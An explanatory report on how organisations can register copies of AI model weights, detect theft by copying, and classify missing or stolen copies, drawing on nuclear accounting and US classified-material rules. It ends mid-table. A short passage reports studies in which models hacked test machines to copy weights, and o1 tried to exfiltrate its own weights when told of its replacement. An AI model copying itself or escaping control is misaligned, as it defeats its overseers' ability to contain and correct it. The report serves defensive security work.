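# Tracking and classifying AI model weights that are missing or stolen

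## Model weights, copies and the ways a copy leaves its owner's control

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the running model over the internet. If someone else obtains a copy of private weights, the loss is hard to reverse and often hard to confirm. The developer may know that a copy was stolen, suspect a theft it cannot rule out, or be unable to find a copy listed in its records. Tracking these cases means recording what the organisation knows about each copy and the evidence for it, and changing the record only when the evidence changes.

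### Files and machines

A large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, produces text by passing its input through a long series of calculations with numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over weeks or months, and the training software saves them to disk at intervals. Each saved version is a checkpoint. Later work adds more checkpoints, such as a version tuned for conversation or one compressed to cost less to run. "The weights" of a product usually means the checkpoint now serving customers, but a thief who has last month's checkpoint may have a model that is nearly as capable.

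RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how attackers might steal weights, said the weight files of the leading models at the time were terabytes in size. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the computing vendor Yotta Labs (2026). NVIDIA describes K3's weights as using a four-bit format, or half a byte per number, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. Scaling factors and parts kept at higher precision presumably make up the rest. At 16 bits per number the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes, so one model can exist as files of very different sizes. RAND expected the size of the files to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Size does help, but 1.56 terabytes fits on a portable drive and takes about 21 minutes to transfer over a ten-gigabit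 connection running at full speed.

An AI company keeps a model's weights in several places at once. The training cluster, a large group of linked accelerator chips, holds them in memory during training. Storage servers keep the checkpoints and their backups. To serve customers, the company loads a finished checkpoint onto inference servers. Each is a machine, or group of machines, that performs inference, which means running a trained model on an input. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), these servers normally behave predictably because their only task is to process inputs and return outputs in a consistent format.

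The number and location of a model's copies are harder to control. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights in the memory of accelerator chips, notes that inference runs on rented hardware, in shared data centres and at distant sites, and that the checkpoint stays the same through millions of requests. A popular model therefore exists in many identical copies, some on other firms' equipment. A single running copy may also be split across many accelerators. Moonshot, for example, recommends 64 or more for running K3.

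An AI agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. The software that turns a model into an agent, called a harness, gives the model inputs and carries out the actions that its outputs call for. The harness often runs on a different machine from the inference server, such as a customer's laptop or a rented virtual machine, and exchanges messages with the server over a network. The harness's machine holds the agent's working files and perhaps some passwords, but it need not hold the weights, so an intruder who takes everything on it may not get the model.

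### How a copy gets out

Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data, here model weights, out of the systems meant to hold it. RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, from unpatched software and bribery to armed break-in. An organisation tracking its copies can start by classifying cases more broadly, by who moved the file, because that determines which records to examine. An outsider may break in, an insider may take a copy, an authorised recipient may pass one on, somebody may publish the weights by mistake, or a model acting as an agent may copy its own weights.

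Outsiders often gain access through another company. According to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), researchers at the security firm Wiz tested Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, which host other organisations' models and data, and reached confidential customer material at all three. They reported the flaws, and the providers fixed them.

Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for business customers, discovered two intrusions in October 2026. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that on 6 October the company found someone using internal credentials, and that on 24 October it discovered that intruders had reached its development machines through a breach at an outside cloud provider. Fireworks at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*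 quotes a later statement in which the company acknowledged an impact on "incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. That phrase could mean checkpoints from the middle of a training run, which will usually run, or fragments of files, which usually will not. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, refers to partially created models, whereas 林 refers to incomplete weights. Evidence of access also doesn't establish that the intruders took the files, since they could have opened them without copying them.

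Insiders already have the access that an outsider would have to steal. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, describes a hypothetical laboratory that gives 50 employees full read access and is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The example shows how quickly small doubts about each person add up as more people get access. It is not an estimate for any actual company, because Nevo chose the 98% for the sake of argument and the calculation treats the employees as independent.

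An authorised recipient can be a customer, a research partner, an outside tester or a hosting firm. Meta's LLaMA model leaked through an authorised recipient in 2023. Nevo recalls that Meta was then giving the weights to nearly anyone who asked. The owner's logs may record only a permitted download if the unauthorised copying happens on systems the owner never sees.

Self-exfiltration, in which a model transfers its own weights, depends on the layout of machines described above. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, instructed models to break into deliberately vulnerable test machines and set up working copies there. Some openly published models did this with their own weights, which were stored on the machine where the agent was working. Claude and GPT models could not, because they ran on their developers' servers while the agent's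 commands ran elsewhere, so the researchers gave them another model's weights to copy. A privately held model would first have to gain access, from the machine where its harness runs commands, to one that stores its weights.

A model that can exfiltrate its own weights will not necessarily try to. Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down* reports a 2024 test by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, in which OpenAI's o1 read memos describing its coming replacement and, in 2% of cases, tried to exfiltrate what the test presented as its weights. The setting was staged, and the model is now two years old.

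Self-exfiltration also differs from self-replication and from breaking into outside systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, functional replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. Weights that are copied to a disk but never run do not meet that definition. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, its models got from a test environment to the internet and then into servers at Hugging Face. An intrusion like that does not require a transfer of weights, because a model can keep running where it is and send commands from there.

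Weights can also get out without an attacker. An employee may accidentally upload a checkpoint to a public repository or leave a storage folder open to the internet. Mistakes can also make a later theft possible. RAND's list of methods includes faulty configuration and extra, less secure copies of sensitive data. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes one such mistake, in which an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI published an access key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The security firm GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April, almost two months later.

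### Unauthorised use and distillation

The xAI key opened at least 60 private or specially tuned models to outside queries, but their weights stayed on xAI's servers. When attackers deliberately find an unprotected model or steal a key to run their own work at the owner's expense, security firms call it LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy server that logged more than 127,000 outside requests after the security company Symantec set it up to look like an open AI service. The harm can be serious, but the owner can end it by revoking the key or closing the server, and there is no copy of the weights to trace.

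One intrusion can involve both kinds of loss. Fireworks said the evidence pointed to LLMjacking, but its investigation also found that customers' incomplete models were affected. To decide whether weights are at risk, an investigator therefore needs to know which files the attacker could reach, because the attacker's apparent motive is a poor guide.

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses these terms. RAND includes distillation among its attack methods because its report covers mimicry as well as theft. A record of copies should list distillation separately, because the imitator trains new weights on the teacher's answers without copying the teacher's file. RAND lists model extraction as a separate method. Extraction aims to work out a model's actual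 parameters, for instance from its responses to many queries, and a complete success would amount to a copy even though no one had transferred the file. Most of the experts RAND consulted thought the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

### Why a theft may leave nothing missing

A thief can steal a file by copying it, which leaves the original in place, unaltered and in working order. Unlike a recovered car, the file may now be in someone else's hands too. An attack on the coding company Cursor in 2026 shows how little access copying requires. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026), the attacker used a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks to copy data from a read-only storage area. The data were records of coding sessions, not weights, but weights can be copied the same way. Read-only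 access stops an intruder from changing or deleting files, but not from copying them.

Because a thief can copy weights without removing the original, an organisation can count its copies after a theft and find every one in place. A full count is good evidence that no drive is missing, but it is almost no evidence against copying. A missing copy is also weak evidence of theft, since an engineer may equally have deleted it or moved it without updating the record.

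Evidence of copying has to come chiefly from traces of the transfer or from discovery of the copy. The traces can be incomplete. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which began in 2019, intruders had undetected access to government and company networks for an estimated 14 months. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that investigators know which networks the intruders entered and that very large amounts of information left, but do not fully know what that information was.

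Unlike finding a stolen object, finding a stolen copy of a model's weights may not end the loss, because the thief may have duplicated the file before anyone seized it. The duplicates would be identical, and the recovered file may not record how many exist. An investigation can therefore establish a minimum number of unauthorised copies, but seldom a maximum. One of the few exceptions is a lost drive that was fully encrypted and whose key stayed secure, because nobody without the key can use the model from the drive or from a duplicate of its contents.

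### What a holder can do with the weights

Stealing weights is attractive because training a model costs far more than using it. RAND's 2024 figures, which are for older models, put training costs at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the cost of processing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) at less than half a cent. Anyone holding the weights also needs the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into), some engineering skill and enough hardware. For a model the size of K3, the hardware is a real obstacle for an individual, but much less of one for a company, a state or anyone able to rent it.

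A company that serves a model itself can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do neither when a copy runs on someone else's machine. The copy initially keeps the refusals trained into the model, but a holder can remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes experiments in which one team undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred examples. These are old results on old models, but later experience with published weights has been similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have tuned numerous models with published weights to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards, and an analysis from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center concludes that the guardrails of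 all such models are probably removable. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data may hold up better, according to the same 2025 report, because the model then has less harmful knowledge to expose.

Some of the danger from a stolen model decreases with time, because a competitor gains less from it once better models are on sale. Nevo worried more about a model that could help someone do something terrible, and such a model keeps that capability after its developer releases a successor.

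The owner has no general way to switch off a stolen copy. Ordinary weight files are data, with nothing in them that contacts the developer or needs its permission to run. Revoking keys, closing accounts and shutting down inference servers affect only the systems the owner controls. Air and colleagues found that the copies in their experiments, once installed, ran without any outside service. To stop a copy, somebody has to find the machine it runs on and gain the legal or technical power to shut it down, then do the same for every other copy.

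## Keeping count of copies, and what it means for one to be accounted for

An organisation can notice that a copy of its weights is missing only if it knew the copy existed. It therefore needs a copy register, which lists every authorised copy of a model with its location, custodian and the date it was last verified. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, commits developers who sign it to keeping a registry of this kind for unreleased models, but it does not define when a copy counts as accounted for. The definition below combines stocktaking practices from other fields, mainly the nuclear industry, and has no official standing.

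A copy is accounted for when it is at the location in the register, a named person or team has custody of it, its contents match the cryptographic hash on record, and somebody has checked all this recently. The maximum interval between checks is a matter of choice; US rules for the most sensitive nuclear material allow at most six months. A copy that meets every condition except the recent check is overdue for a check. A registered copy that a search cannot find is unaccounted for.

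### Matching a file to its entry

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. It is also infeasible to construct another file with the same hash. An auditor can therefore check a 1.56-terabyte checkpoint against one line of text. This requires reading the whole file, which takes about 26 minutes at a gigabyte per second.

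The auditor has to compute the hash from the current file, because a value that the storage system saved when the file was first written shows only what was there then. An intruder who can edit the reference value can replace the file without causing a mismatch, so that value needs protection too. For the software that guards the weights, RAND recommends keeping a read-only, hashed reference copy and frequently comparing the software in use against it. A separate RAND table of security controls applies hashing, checksums and digital signatures to the weights themselves, mainly to detect tampering.

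A hash identifies a specific file, so the same weights have a new hash after someone converts them to another format, compresses them to four bits or encrypts them with a different key. The register therefore needs a hash for each stored version, with a note of whether it describes the encrypted or the decrypted file. To recognise an altered stolen copy, investigators need fingerprints, which are properties of the model that survive such changes. A matching hash also does not show how many other identical files exist.

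### What belongs in the register

Intermediate checkpoints make up much of the list. A training run that saves one every six hours for 90 days produces 360. Software may delete the older ones automatically, but a thief could take any of them until it does. RAND's table of controls recommends a central inventory of production models, which would leave out most of these checkpoints.

Fine-tuned and compressed versions need their own entries, linked to the checkpoint they came from. Some fine-tuning produces only a small add-on file that is useless without the original model, and the register should record that dependence. Incomplete copies can matter too. RAND warns that, for models made up of many specialised parts, as little as 25% of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. An organisation therefore has to decide how large a fragment must be to get an entry.

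Backups and cloud replicas are easy to overlook because software creates them. A storage system may keep three replicas of every file in case a disk fails. The register can treat these as one copy if the same access controls cover all three and one deletion removes them all. A replica in another region, or a snapshot that will outlive the original, is a separate copy. Inference servers hold weights in memory, and the EU code commits signatories to decrypting weights only into memory that does not persist. The register can list which servers load the model and when, without counting each load as a new stored copy.

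An owner relies on partners and outside evaluators to report on the copies they hold. When a copy changes hands, the sender can record its hash, and the recipient can recompute the hash on arrival and sign for the copy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material for peaceful purposes, similarly matches senders' and recipients' reports of shipments between sites and sends governments a statement of the results twice a year. It also uses codes to show whether a site measured the material itself, relied on another site's measurement or carried forward an old one. A copy register could use similar codes to distinguish hashes the owner computed from those a partner reported.

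The custodian of a copy should not be the only person who can change its entry in the register. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies this principle to plants holding strategic nuclear material. *Quality assurance and accounting requirements* (eCFR) requires these plants to arrange duties so that one unit's work checks another's, and to keep their accounting records for at least three years. Old entries matter for weights too, because a theft may be discovered long after it happened, and investigators will need to know which copies existed at the time. The register itself needs tight security because a thief could use it to locate every copy.

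### Recording a deletion

If staff remove an entry when they delete a copy, nobody can later tell whether the copy was destroyed or lost. The entry should stay and record the date and method of deletion, the names of those who did and checked it, and the evidence.

The IAEA's categories for nuclear material apply well to model weights. A measured discard is material that a plant has measured, or estimated from measurements, and disposed of so that it is no longer suitable for nuclear use. Retained waste is material that is unrecoverable for the time being but still in storage. It leaves the inventory but remains under IAEA safeguards. A third category, "other loss", covers accidental loss and theft. A checkpoint in a cloud service's recycle bin resembles retained waste, because an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can restore it.

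Ordinary deletion often removes only the system's pointer to a file, leaving the data on the disk until something overwrites it. Snapshots and backups may also survive. To destroy the copy, an organisation can overwrite the storage, use the drive's built-in erase function or shred the drive. If it stored the weights only in encrypted form, it can instead destroy every copy of the key. This method suits cloud storage, where customers cannot reach the physical disks, but it fails if anyone kept the key or a decrypted copy.

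Verifying a deletion starts before the file is deleted, with a hash check to confirm that it is the one in the register. Afterwards, a second person can search the storage and its backups for remaining copies. If the drive was shredded, that person can file its serial number with the destruction record. Verification is weaker when a partner holds the copy. A partner can prove that it has a file by answering questions that require the file's contents, but no such test can prove that it has kept no copy. The owner usually has to accept a certificate of deletion, perhaps with a contractual right to inspect.

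Current codes give little guidance on any of this. None of the EU code's six objectives for protecting unreleased weights mentions deletion. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code intended as groundwork for an international standard, does call for secure disposal of data at the end of its life, according to a summary by the policy database AGORA (*UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, 2025).

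### Comparing the register with what exists

Reconciliation means comparing the register with the results of an independent search and explaining every difference. It begins with a cut-off time, because the counters could otherwise miss a copy that is moved during the count or count it at both ends. The NRC requires cut-off procedures in nuclear inventories to prevent both errors. The counters then work out which copies should exist at the cut-off time by taking the copies present at the last count, adding those created or received since, and subtracting those deleted or returned.

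The next step is to search all the storage that the organisation controls, including laptops and cloud accounts, for copies of the weights. Checking only the locations in the register would reveal missing copies but not extra ones. Weight files are easy to recognise by their size and format unless someone has split, renamed or encrypted them.

Finally, the counters match each file to an entry. Comparing totals is not enough, as this invented example shows.

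| Copy | Location in the register | Search result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, final checkpoint | Main storage | Present, hash matches | Accounted for |
| B, backup of A | Second site | Present, hash matches | Accounted for |
| C, four-bit version | Inference cluster | Present, hash differs | Investigate for a new conversion or tampering |
| D, checkpoint from mid-training | Research storage | No file | Unaccounted for |
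| E, evaluator's copy | Evaluator's server | Evaluator reports a matching hash | Accounted for on the evaluator's report |
| Second copy of A | None | Present on an engineer's server | Found but not registered |

The register lists five copies and the search located five, yet three lines of the table need an investigation.

Copy D is a registered copy that the search did not find. An automatic clean-up may have deleted it, or an engineer may have moved it, and investigators can often find out what happened from the storage logs. If they can't, they should check whether a drive or server is also missing, since anyone who has the hardware may have the weights.

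The copy on the engineer's server is a found copy that nobody registered. Its location is known, but it shows that someone could copy the weights without registering the copy, so there may be others. The explanation is usually innocent. For example, a researcher may have wanted the file closer to an experiment. But intruders often gather files in one place before sending them out, so an unexplained copy could be a theft in progress. Staff should preserve the file's creation time and the name of the account that wrote it before anyone removes the copy.

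When the investigation ends, the organisation updates the register and leaves the earlier entry visible. The IAEA distinguishes a correction, which fixes an identified mistake and refers to the original entry, from an adjustment, which records a difference between the books and the stock. The organisation can correct the entry if the logs show who deleted D. If the logs contain no evidence of what happened, it should record D as unaccounted for, even if deletion seems the most likely explanation.

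### How nuclear plants test a discrepancy

Nuclear plants face the same problem with material that they have to measure as well as count. The IAEA takes an area of a plant, and the period between two stocktakes, and compares the amount that should be there with the amount present. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

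Receipts include every other increase, such as material produced in a reactor, and shipments include every other decrease. Suppose a plant opens with 100.0 kg of plutonium, receives 20.0 kg, ships 15.0 kg and measures 104.2 kg at the close. It should have 105.0 kg, so MUF is 0.8 kg.

That figure alone does not show that any plutonium has left, because every measurement has some error and processing can leave material behind in equipment. If the standard error of the whole balance is 0.5 kg, the shortfall is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 standard deviations. With normally distributed errors and no real loss, a shortfall at least that large would occur in about one stocktake in 18.

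The NRC calls the same quantity the inventory difference. Under its rule as of July 2026, plants holding strategic material must take a physical inventory at least every six months and calculate the difference within 45 days of starting the inventory. They must investigate and report any difference that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed mass, which is 200 grams for plutonium. The 0.8 kg difference in the example exceeds 200 grams but not three standard errors (1.5 kg), so this rule would not require the plant to investigate or report it.

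The plant would still have to report, because its measurements are too imprecise. The same rule requires a report when the standard error is 0.1% or more of the active inventory, which reflects the material held and moved during the period. Even if all four quantities in the example counted in full, the active inventory would be 239.2 kg and the limit about 0.24 kg, less than half the plant's 0.5 kg standard error. A large error can hide a large theft. With the alarm set at 1.5 kg, a real loss of 1.5 kg would trigger it only half the time.

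A reportable difference is first compared with the plant's past differences. The NRC can order a second stocktake, and the plant must adjust its books to match the physical result. To catch small losses that recur, US rules in eCFR include a trend analysis of results from each process, and the IAEA defines a cumulative MUF that adds up several periods. Four consecutive shortfalls of 0.8 kg would total 3.2 kg. If the errors were independent, the standard error of that total would be 1.0 kg, so the total would be 3.2 standard errors from zero even though no single period stood out. The US figures may have changed since July, because an executive order required the NRC to finish revising all its regulations by late November 2026, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

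### Why a stolen copy leaves the balance at zero

The IAEA expects some material unaccounted for (MUF) where a plant processes powders or liquids. Where the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure should be investigated. Copies of weights are also separate items. Measurement error can't explain a missing checkpoint, so a discrepancy of even one copy needs an explanation.

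The comparison fails for theft by copying, which, unlike the removal of plutonium, leaves no shortfall. Suppose a register opens with 40 copies of a model, gains 12, loses 9 to deletion and closes with 43. The balance is 40 + 12 − 9 − 43 = 0. If an intruder duplicated one of those copies and sent the duplicate to another country, 13 copies were actually created and 10 left. The register undercounts both figures by one, so the errors cancel and the balance is still zero.

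A perfect inventory can therefore show which checkpoints existed on a given date, where they were and who had access to them. Investigators can use it to work out what a thief could have stolen and from where, and so which machines' records of outbound traffic to examine. It cannot show that nobody stole anything. If a forgotten server holds a copy missing from the inventory, investigators will not know to check that server.

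### What current standards require

RAND's 2024 report describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for increasingly capable attackers. At SL2, researchers may make untracked copies on the internal network, but the company must either block copies that break its security requirements or search for them regularly. SL3, which RAND designed to withstand criminal groups and insiders, requires the company to keep its weights in a few centrally managed locations. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each duplication, and the approval fixes the number of copies in advance. At most 20 people may have the ability to make copies.

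RAND sets no maximum number of copies, and the experts it consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought security was impossible without cutting that number to something like the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

The EU code is more explicit about the registry. Its signatories commit to account for every stored copy of unreleased weights in a secure internal registry of devices and locations, with alerts when someone copies weights to a device that the company does not manage. They must also check at least every six months which people and software have permission to access the weights. However, the appendix sets no interval for comparing the registry with what is in storage, and it does not limit the number of copies. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* describes the security chapter as relevant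 only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft for the highest security level, restricts copying by other means. Sensitive operations on the weights require two authorised people. Each isolated "weight enclave" stays within one facility, and its outbound connection is so slow that large transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. A full copy moving between sites is therefore on a drive that a custodian can sign for and count, much as a nuclear plant counts its items. The draft's configuration management section includes no inventory of weights, but this is weak evidence about what the finished standard will require, because this version covers only measures that take years to prepare and assumes that most existing high-security controls will also apply.

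Companies' own safety frameworks also contain commitments about weights. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It notes that every policy in the original August 2024 study committed the developer to securing weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves. However, a company could make that commitment without keeping a complete register of copies.

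## Status categories for a missing or stolen copy

A copy register sorts copies into accounted for and unaccounted for. An organisation needs finer categories to deal with a lost drive, an intruder on a storage server or a file that turns up for sale. Governments have long needed such categories for their secrets. The closest precedents for AI weights are two sets of US rules, one for cryptographic keys and one for classified information that contractors hold.

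### How US rules classify lost secrets

Communications security (COMSEC) is the protection of government messages, and COMSEC material includes the keys that encrypt them. Anyone who obtains a key may be able to read the messages sent with it. The US Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Incidents* (1995) applied a national instruction, NTISSI 4003, to that service. Under that instruction, an evaluating authority, usually the office that controls the key, places each incident in one of three categories.

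Contractors work under different rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting requirements* section requires them to report any loss, compromise or suspected compromise of classified information. The accompanying definitions, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), describe compromise as an unauthorised disclosure but omit loss and suspected compromise. The Defense Security Service's *Administrative Inquiry (AI) Process Job Aid* (2011), a guide to an earlier version of the rules, defines all three.

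| Source | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | Compromise | The material is irretrievably lost, or there is clear proof that it became available to an unauthorised person |
| | Compromise cannot be ruled out | The material "could have been made available to an unauthorized person", but there is no clear proof that it was |
| | No compromise | There is clear proof that the material did not become available to an unauthorised person |
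| Defense Security Service | Loss | The information is or was outside its custodian's control, and nobody can find it or determine what became of it |
| | Compromise | A "confirmed disclosure" of identifiable information to specified unauthorised people |
| | Suspected compromise | Unauthorised people may have gained access, and a reasonable person would conclude that they probably did |

The contractor guide also allows a finding that none of its three categories applies.

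The two schemes set different thresholds for their middle categories. In the Air Force's scheme for keys, "no compromise" requires clear proof, so "compromise cannot be ruled out" can cover anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty. In the contractors' scheme, "suspected compromise" applies only when disclosure is more likely than not. An incident with a one-in-five chance of disclosure would therefore fall in the Air Force's middle category but not in the contractors'.

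The Air Force guidance treats some doubtful cases as compromises. A lost key is a compromise, and so is a key that staff believe they destroyed but have no record of destroying. If a missing key turns up, it still counts as a compromise unless someone can show that it was secure throughout. When a person with access to keys is absent without permission, the starting category is "compromise cannot be ruled out", and the unit must immediately inventory everything that person could reach.

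This strictness works for a military unit because the unit can replace a key. Messages already sent may still be exposed, but the old key will not open new ones. A developer cannot do the same with weights, because training a new model does not stop the old one from working. Recording every missing checkpoint as a theft would make the developer's records less accurate without making the weights any safer.

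Two of the Air Force's procedures suit weights better. The first separates the evaluation of an incident from the response to it. An authority may replace a key as a precaution and later find that there was no compromise, or find a compromise and decide that replacing the key is not worthwhile. The second assigns the investigation and the choice of category to different people. Under the template letter for appointing an investigator, that officer gathers facts and makes recommendations, and the controlling authority evaluates the incident.

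A report can also come before any conclusion. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a *COMSEC incident* is any occurrence that potentially endangers security, while a *COMSEC insecurity* is an incident that someone has investigated and found to endanger it. The 1995 instruction is a precedent, not a statement of current practice. The US Air Force had replaced it at least twice by the end of 2000, when it issued *Reporting COMSEC Deviations* (2000).

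### The presumption of loss

Staff who cannot find an item can keep saying indefinitely that they are still looking for it. The US Department of Defense (2016) addressed this in its manual for contractors by treating classified material that nobody could locate within a reasonable time as "presumed to be lost until an investigation determines otherwise". The manual did not define a reasonable time. The reporting section now in force refers to a "presumed loss" but does not repeat the sentence.

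Under this presumption, anyone who believes in an innocent explanation must provide evidence for it. For example, someone who thinks an automatic clean-up deleted a checkpoint needs some record of the deletion. An organisation that adopts this rule should set the search period before a copy goes missing. Five working days might be reasonable for a checkpoint on the organisation's own servers, and a longer period for a drive in another country.

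The rule presumes only that the copy is missing, not that anyone stole it.

A write-off is not final either. Contractors must report when material they had removed from their records turns up again. The same rule would be useful for weights. If a backup drive reappears in a cupboard after three years, the organisation knows where it is, but someone may have copied it in the meantime.

### Why one scale is not enough

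In the contractor categories, loss describes where the information is and compromise describes who has seen it, so the categories are not a scale of seriousness. A document that an employee leaves in a taxi is lost, even if nobody reads it. If a visitor photographs a document and puts it back on the desk, the document is compromised but was never lost.

The meaning of "compromise" also varies between rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for a separate defence programme include under the term violations of security policy in which disclosure or copying "may have occurred". The word "compromise" in a report under those rules therefore does not show whether anyone obtained the information.

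An organisation tracking weights might be tempted to use a ladder that runs from safe through at risk, missing and stolen to in use. Three invented cases show where it breaks down:

- Police have seized a stolen drive and are holding it in an evidence store, switched off.
- An unknown company sells access to a model whose answers carry the fingerprint of a private one. Nobody knows where its servers are or how it got the weights.
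- An unencrypted backup drive has disappeared from an office, and there is no sign of a break-in.

The seized drive is certainly stolen, but it is the only one of the three copies that nobody can currently run. The copy behind the unknown company's service is in use, but investigators may not have completed the earlier steps or learned how the theft happened. The backup drive may only have been misplaced. Seizing a drive would also move a case down the ladder, even though the theft is no less certain.

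The confusion arises because one scale covers whether a copy left, where it is and whether anyone is running it. Investigators can know any one of these without knowing the others.

### Three separate fields

The scheme below has a separate field for each question. It adapts the US rules above and ordinary stocktaking to AI weights, and no standards body has adopted it.

| Field | Value | Evidence needed |
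|---|---|---|
| Departure | Ruled out | Proof that covers every route by which the weights could have left, for the whole time they were exposed |
| | Not ruled out | A possible route out, or a missing copy, with records that neither show nor exclude a transfer |
| | Suspected | A specific sign of a transfer, such as unexplained outbound traffic about the size of the file |
| | Confirmed | Proof that the weights reached somewhere outside the systems meant to hold them, such as a recovered file with a matching hash |
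| Whereabouts | Located | A particular machine, drive or storage account, and a dated check that the copy is there |
| | Unlocated | None; this is the value until someone can show where the copy is |
| | Verified destroyed | A destruction record for this particular copy, checked by a second person |
| Activity | Observed running | Direct evidence of this copy in use, such as a running process on a seized machine |
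| | Shown to be inactive | Control of the hardware that holds the copy, or proof that its holder cannot decrypt it |
| | Unknown | None; this is the value until there is evidence either way |

The standard for "ruled out" is as high as the Air Force's standard for "no compromise". Receiving no alert is not enough to meet it, because the monitoring may have missed the transfer or not covered the right machine. Most new cases will therefore start as "not ruled out".

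The status is "not ruled out" when someone had an opportunity to take the weights, and "suspected" when there is also a sign that someone used it. For example, an intruder who could read the checkpoint folder had an opportunity, and it would be a sign if the same intruder packed the folder into an archive and then deleted the archive. This differs from the contractor guide, which requires disclosure to be more likely than not. Early in an investigation, investigators may be unable to estimate that probability, but they can say whether they have found an archive.

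A copy should be classed as "located" only if its location is known precisely enough for somebody to act on. The name of a country or a criminal group isn't precise enough, although it belongs in the evidence. A copy classed as "verified destroyed" is always also classed as "shown to be inactive", since a destroyed copy cannot run. Evidence of destruction or inactivity applies only to the copy that somebody examined.

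Each record covers one stored version of a model in one incident. If an intruder reached three checkpoints, there are three records, because the logs may show that one left but contain no useful evidence about the other two. A record has one entry for departure and separate lines for each copy's whereabouts and activity. Those lines stay blank if departure is "not ruled out" and no registered copy is missing, because there may be no copy to look for, and listing hypothetical ones would overstate the organisation's losses.

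After a confirmed theft of readable weights, the record also needs a line for possible duplicates. For example, if a thief steals a backup drive and the police recover it three weeks later, the departure remains "confirmed" and the drive is marked "located" and "shown to be inactive". The line for duplicates is marked "unlocated" and "unknown", because the thief had three weeks to copy the weights.

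### The rest of the record

A status is of little use to anyone who cannot see the reasons for it. The evidence field should list each item of evidence, who collected it and what period it covers. It should also include evidence against the status and note any gaps, such as a week whose logs no longer exist. Contractors' final reports have to give specific reasons for concluding that a loss or compromise did or did not occur.

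The confidence field describes how well the evidence supports the chosen status, not how likely theft is. Investigators might record "not ruled out" with high confidence because they have read every surviving log and know that the missing ones cannot be recovered. The same status with low confidence could mean that nobody has read the logs yet. More work could change the second assessment but probably not the first. A scale of low, moderate and high is enough if a sentence of explanation goes with each rating.

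Every record also needs an owner, who keeps it current and makes sure the next review happens. The owner can propose a status, but someone else should approve it, and that person should not have run the storage system or led the investigation. The Air Force applied the same principle when a controlling authority caused an incident involving its own material, by having a headquarters office evaluate the report.

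The important dates are when the weights were first exposed, when someone discovered the problem and when the current status took effect. Exposure may come months before discovery, and its date determines how far back investigators have to search. Later readers can use the status date to work out which evidence the approver could have seen.

A provisional status need not take long to assign. The Air Force gave the evaluating authority 24 hours to evaluate or otherwise respond to the first report on a key in current use. A unit that had not finished its final report within 30 days had to send an update every 30 days until it did. Monthly reviews would be a reasonable starting point for an active case involving weights.

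When a copy is reclassified, its record keeps the old status and adds the new one, the evidence for it and the name of the person who approved it. Whether a long period without news can count as evidence depends on how likely the searches were to find something.

### Difficult cases

The invented cases in this table each fit badly into a division between safe and stolen copies.

| Case | Departure | Whereabouts | Activity |
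|---|---|---|---|
| Logs prove that 30% of a checkpoint left | Confirmed for that part | Unlocated | Unknown |
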